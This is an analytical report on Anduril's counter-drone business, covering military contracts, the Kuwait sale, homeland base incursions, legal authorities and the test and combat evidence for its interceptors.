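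In October 2026 the Army awarded Anduril another contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend its next-generation command network to more units (Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). That network also runs on Lattice.

### The Kuwait sale

The $1.98 billion sale to Kuwait would be worth twice the SOCOM ceiling, but it may not be final. The State Department approved it on 5 June 2026, two days after Iranian missiles and drones hit Kuwait's airport and killed one person. Kuwait probably made its request before that week's attacks, although C4ISRNET (2026) wrote that the request followed them. Breaking Defense's *US approves $2B sale of Anduril counter-drone systems to Kuwait* noted that such cases often take months or years to reach an announcement. Kuwait also had reason to ask earlier, since Iran had been attacking Gulf states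 since the start of its war with the United States and Israel.

Approval allows the sale but does not commit Kuwait to buy anything, and quantities and prices often change in negotiation. Congress rarely blocks such sales, and its 30-day period to block this one ended in early July. As of early December, no signed contract appears to be public.

Zafer Al Ajami, a retired Kuwaiti air force colonel, told Breaking Defense that cheap Shahed drones had overwhelmed the country's Patriot batteries and that the new equipment was designed for such attacks. Of the two interceptors on Kuwait's list, only Roadrunner-M suits a drone of that size, so how well the purchase protects against Shaheds will depend heavily on how many Roadrunners it includes.

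### One integrator or several?

One argument for a single integrator is that it saves time. Without one, SOCOM would need separate contracts to buy a promising new radar, connect it to the command software, and maintain it. If the finished system missed a drone, each supplier could blame the others. With an integrator, SOCOM places an order under an existing contract and can hold one company responsible.

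Compatibility is the other main advantage. Parks Hughes, who manages Anduril's air defence business, told DefenseScoop that the fundamental challenge in stopping drones is detecting, tracking and identifying them. That is harder when a base's sensors cannot share data. Hughes was promoting Lattice, but Ross's task force reached a similar view after its own tests. The Army may also save money, because it says its agreement ends the extra charges it paid when buying Anduril's products through other contractors (U.S. Army).

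Anduril has the same conflict of interest here as with Lattice, because it sells many of the products it is supposed to integrate. An integrator could connect a rival's jammer slowly, or quote a high price to do it, while its own jammer is ready on the first day. SOCOM's slides suggest that the command, not Anduril, decides what to adopt, which would give it some protection. But SOCOM also buys Anduril's products through the contract, as the Pulsar-Lite order shows.

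HigherGov's records list no subcontracts for the Ghost Shield, EFS-Lite, dismounted hardware and upkeep orders. Anduril may have supplied nearly everything itself, or it may have bought parts and equipment in ways the database doesn't capture, so the lack of listed subcontracts is weak evidence of favouritism. A breakdown of SOCOM's spending by manufacturer would be much stronger evidence either way.

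A second worry is that the customer will be unable to switch suppliers. Once troops have trained on Lattice and dozens of sensors depend on it, a competitor has to be good enough to justify replacing all those connections. The National Nuclear Security Administration bought a counter-drone system from Anduril for the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, for up to $32.1 million and without competition, on the grounds that only one company could provide it, according to HigherGov's *89233126DNA000072-89233126FNA400748*. Anduril may have had the only suitable product, but a buyer without alternatives has little power to bargain.

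Dependence on Anduril also exposes the military to the company's finances. Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, points out that orders under the Army agreement have fixed prices, so Anduril must absorb any overruns. Boeing survived losing more than $7 billion on the KC-46 tanker under a fixed-price arrangement, but a much younger company might struggle with losses on that scale, and so might the Army units that rely on it. Steckman replied that moving this risk from government to industry is the goal, because it gives companies a reason to deliver on time. The arrangement works as long as the company can cover the overruns.

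The Pentagon has also given counter-drone work to companies other than Anduril. In May 2026, JIATF 401 awarded a contract worth up to $500 million to Perennial Autonomy, whose products include the Merops interceptor, according to Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*. In September, officials announced ten more counter-drone awards to several companies. They had obligated only $50 million, less than one percent of the total, and the rest depended on funding from Congress, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*.

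Competition therefore looks strong for interceptors and much weaker for the software that connects them. The Army's contract notice calls Lattice "proprietary, open-architecture", meaning that Anduril owns it but other companies can connect to it. A base can replace an interceptor that performs poorly without changing much else, but replacing Lattice would mean reconnecting every sensor and weapon and retraining the operators. Relying on a single integrator is easier to justify if the government can replace Lattice at a tolerable cost, for example by owning the technical descriptions of the connections and periodically testing a rival system on them. SOCOM's ordering period runs until January 2032, but it may have to decide sooner if spending approaches the contract's ceiling.

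## Where have the systems been used, and how well have they worked?

Contracts are evidence that the military wants Anduril's equipment, but not of how well it stops drones. Most of the public evidence about its performance comes from bases inside the United States, and much of that is about one transportable set of equipment.

### The fly-away kit

US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, sends its "fly-away kit" to bases that cannot deal with drones on their own. The kit has a mobile Sentry trailer, an Anvil launch box, two Wisp sensors and two Pulsar units, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base* (2026). A crew can jam a small drone with Pulsar or ram it with Anvil.

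Northern Command took delivery of the kit in September 2025 during Falcon Peak 25.2, a counter-drone experiment at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. On the last two days, it showed the kit to officials and allies on an island test range. In the Air Force's account, *Falcon Peak highlights need to counter UAS threat*, Stewart reports that the trailer detected and tracked a drone, then an Anvil took off and knocked it down. This is better evidence than Anduril's own footage because a government customer ran the event. But the demonstration was staged, the crew presumably knew a drone was coming, and Stewart does not say how many attempts it took.

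A more demanding trial followed in October at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which has nuclear-capable bombers and nuclear missiles. Most of the 11 people Northern Command sent had no counter-drone background and had first seen the equipment 30 days earlier; one had spent most of his career loading aircraft. According to the command's account in *USNORTHCOM's Counter-UAS Fly-Away Kit Achieves Operational Certification* (Mobility Engineering Technology), they successfully engaged more than 100 targets over several cold, wet and windy days and earned certification as an operational team.

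Minot is good evidence that a small, newly trained crew can move the kit and run it in bad weather. It is much weaker evidence of how often the kit succeeds, because Northern Command did not report how many targets got through, how many came at once, or how many the crew jammed and how many it rammed. The command's own programme manager also set the challenge.

The kit's first publicly known use against real intruders came in the early hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. General Gregory Guillot, who heads Northern Command, told the Senate in a written statement on 19 March that the kit had detected and defeated small drones over a "strategic" American installation. DefenseScoop's *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* explains that the military sometimes uses that word for sites linked to nuclear weapons, but the command would not confirm such a link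 or name the base.

A Northern Command spokesperson told DefenseScoop on 24 March that there had been several incursions and that the kit "engaged its jamming protocol during these incidents". In its coverage of the testimony, Military Times described how Anvil rams drones but did not report that one had flown, and nothing else public suggests that one did.

A "defeated" drone may have crashed, landed, hovered or flown home after being jammed, and the spokesperson would not say whether anyone had recovered one. The command had not established any hostile intent either. If the pilots were hobbyists using ordinary radio links, their drones would have been among the easiest to jam. The incident shows that the equipment worked outside an exercise, but not that it would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

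Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to B-52 bombers, may have faced better-prepared drone pilots a week or so later. Between 9 and 15 March, its security forces saw waves of 12 to 15 drones that resisted jamming, according to a confidential briefing document that ABC News reported on and The War Zone quoted in *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*. There is no public evidence that the fly-away kit was at Barksdale, so this was not necessarily a failure of Pulsar. Anduril built Anvil for this kind of case, but there is still no public example of an Anvil stopping an intruder over an American base.

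### What "about a quarter" means

At the same Senate hearing, Guillot said the military was defeating "about a quarter" of the drones it detected over its installations, up from almost none a year earlier. That figure covers military installations generally, though some reports mention it alongside the fly-away kit. Northern Command had only one kit at the time, so other equipment probably accounts for most of the improvement.

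The figure also doesn't show how often the weapons work, because it is the share of detected drones that were defeated, and a base may detect a drone without having anything to stop it with. Suppose sensors detect 100 drones and crews defeat 25. The equipment worked five times out of six if crews tried to stop 30 drones, but only one time in four if they tried to stop all 100. Guillot did not say how many drones crews tried to stop.

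Better sensors can also lower the figure, since they detect drones that nobody would have noticed before. Guillot told senators that improved detection might explain some of the rise in sightings. A spokesperson counted 230 incursions over military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 the following year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026). A quarter of 420 would be roughly 105 drones a year. Incursions were still surging in early December 2026, according to Vincent's *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (2026).

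### What the law allows

A base may also let a drone go for legal reasons. American law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one is normally a federal crime. The military's main exemption is section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets military personnel, civilian staff and trained contractors track a drone, intercept its control signal, warn its pilot, jam it, seize it, or use "reasonable force" to destroy it.

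The exemption applies only at "covered" sites in the United States. The Pentagon chooses these sites through a risk assessment, and each must serve one of the missions listed in the law, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence or special operations. The defence secretary can add other bases that are closed to the public, but must certify each one as critical to national defence.

On 8 December 2025 the secretary signed guidance that loosened the Pentagon's rules for acting against drones. Previously, commanders could act against a drone only inside the base's fence line. The new guidance drops that limit and counts unauthorised surveillance of a designated site as a threat, so an unarmed drone with a camera can now be a lawful target. It also lets the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments designate covered sites, according to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated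 Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. It does not specify how far beyond the fence a commander may act. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense only that commanders should coordinate any action outside the fence.

Several limits remain:

- The Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA when its measures might affect civil aviation. A commander who plans to use a jammer, for example, has to make sure it won't interfere with nearby airports.
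- Crews must consider privacy, property damage and the risk of injury. Where practicable, they must identify or warn the pilot before jamming the drone or using force, unless that would endanger people or spoil an investigation.
- Each base needs a defence plan that covers the equipment it intends to use. Minot had completed one in 2019, and Northern Command helped the base revise it to allow for the fly-away kit.

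Paperwork could therefore delay the use of a kit that has already arrived, although commanders always keep the right of self-defence. The authority under section 130i expires at the end of 2030. Until then, the law requires the Pentagon to publish yearly counts of the drones it detects and the actions it takes against them.

The Safer Skies Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gives state and local police a path to stopping dangerous drones themselves, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. It also extends the Justice and Homeland Security departments' counter-drone powers through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026).

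### The Marine Corps programme

The Marine Corps is installing Anduril's equipment permanently. In March 2025 it awarded Anduril a competitive contract to produce, deploy and maintain counter-drone systems for its bases. By May 2026, five installations had the system, which detects drones with radar, cameras and passive sensors but can stop them only by jamming or other non-kinetic means. The product manager, Deidre Hooks, told Marine Corps Systems Command that the system had already "deterred" drones in restricted airspace. That means it has faced real intruders, but "deterred" could include drones whose pilots turned back, and Hooks gave no numbers.

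The Marines plan to add Anvil to the system. In a test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona on 10 March 2026, the system with Anvil destroyed "various" Group 1 and Group 2 drones. The programme office says it tests such additions under realistic conditions, but it has not published how many targets there were, how fast they flew or whether any were missed. The speeds matter most for Group 2, because hitting a slow drone shows little about Anvil's chances against a fast one.

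The Marine Corps intends to equip 34 installations by the end of fiscal 2033, in September of that year. After the first five, that leaves 29 to equip in a little over seven years, or about four a year. Until Anvil arrives, the Anduril system at the first five will have trouble stopping a drone that flies without a radio link or satellite navigation.

Northern Command held the Falcon Peak 26.2 exercise at Yuma in September 2026, with Lattice as the new element. *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) includes a photograph of a pile of parts from downed drones. The participants clearly brought some drones down, but the photograph doesn't show which weapon did it or how many drones escaped.

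### Roadrunner on land and at sea

In an October 2024 press release, which Frag Out Magazine carried, Anduril said that Roadrunner had been deployed for "Combat Evaluation" since January of that year and called it "combat-validated". It did not define either term or mention a shootdown, so Roadrunner may have destroyed attackers or only stood ready to do so. The War Zone reports that American special operations forces have fielded Roadrunner-M on land, but it found few details of how they have used it.

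The Navy's interest came largely from the cost of fighting in and around the Red Sea. Over 15 months, its ships fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles at aerial threats, according to The War Zone's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers*. These missiles alone cost roughly $640 million, at about $2.5 million per SM-2 and $4.3 million per SM-6. In March 2025 Admiral Daryl Caudle, then head of US Fleet Forces Command, said that destroyers escorting the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* would deploy with both Roadrunner and Raytheon's Coyote. A Coyote reportedly costs about $100,000, well below Roadrunner's price.

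Two months later, *Commercial cruise missile deployed on Navy destroyer, potential pathway to new capacity* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the destroyer *The Sullivans* had already carried Roadrunner in the Red Sea. Several unnamed sources described this first known use of Roadrunner from a ship as part of an assessment.

The evidence for Coyote is stronger. The War Zone's *Coyote Loitering Drone Interceptors Have Arrived On U.S. Navy Destroyers* reports that Navy photographs of two of the *Ford*'s escorts show launchers that closely match Coyote's land-based ones, and nothing like Roadrunner's upright nest. A Navy spokesperson has since confirmed a new launcher that holds eight Coyotes instead of four, according to Naval News' *Mystery U.S. Navy Launcher Identified as Upgraded Coyote Missile Launcher* (2026).

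| Destroyer | Interceptor | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Sullivans* | Roadrunner | Unnamed people | Sherman |
| *Jason Dunham* | Coyote, Roadrunner or both, at least in tests | Earlier Naval News reporting | The War Zone |
| *Bainbridge* | Coyote | Navy photographs | The War Zone |
| *Winston S. Churchill* | Coyote | Navy photographs | The War Zone |
| *Carl M. Levin* | Coyote | Navy spokesperson and a military photograph | Naval News |
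| *Paul Hamilton* | Coyote | Photograph taken in San Diego | Naval News |

Everstine, in *U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers*, reported in 2026 that the Navy had installed Coyote and Roadrunner on four destroyers after "some real-world successes in the Middle East". This is consistent with the photographs if some ships carry Coyote and others Roadrunner, or if a Roadrunner nest was out of view. But the photographs and the Navy's spokesperson confirm only Coyote aboard particular ships. The evidence for Roadrunner consists of trade-press reports and an admiral's statement of what the Navy planned.

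Naval News reports that American forces used Coyote in the Iran war, sometimes as the last line of defence for critical infrastructure. *Inside Anduril*, a Fortune profile (Garfinkle, 2026), reports that Anduril's air defence systems were also in the Middle East and that the company sends its own staff to work alongside troops at threatened bases, but it does not mention an interception. As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor Anduril appears to have publicly confirmed that a Roadrunner has shot down a hostile drone or aircraft, in that war or anywhere else.

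Secrecy could explain this, because special operations forces disclose little and the buyer of the 500 Roadrunners is still officially unnamed. But Coyote's use in combat is public, and Anduril would have a strong commercial reason to announce a success if its customers allowed it. A few undisclosed shootdowns would not be surprising, but a long record of them seems less likely.

### The Oregon fire

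In August 2025 an Anvil crashed during a test in Oregon and started a 22-acre (nine-hectare) fire. The incident became widely known through The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which took its title from Anduril's reply. Coverage at the time also described failures of other Anduril products, including two Altius drone crashes in Air Force tests and a Navy test in which more than a dozen unmanned boats running Lattice shut down.

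Anduril argued that failure is part of testing quickly. It called the reported incidents a "tiny fraction" of its tests, The Daily Upside reported in *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. More than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril also suggested that competitors were behind the stories, and its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that this is what happens "when you disrupt an industry".

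A competitor's motives have no bearing on whether the fire happened. The argument about testing is stronger, since a test site is the right place for an interceptor to crash, and a company whose tests never failed would probably be testing too gently. But "tiny fraction" compares only the failures that reached the press with all of Anduril's tests. Anduril has not published the share of Anvil flights that fail or whether that share is falling, which would be more useful.

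Some failures may also happen after delivery. Schimpf told Garfinkle that he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or want to wait another year, and that they almost always take it as it is. That may be sensible for a base with drones overhead and nothing to stop them. It is riskier with Anvil, which is sold on its low collateral damage, because a crash like the one in Oregon could do more harm beside a fuel store than the drone Anvil was sent to stop.
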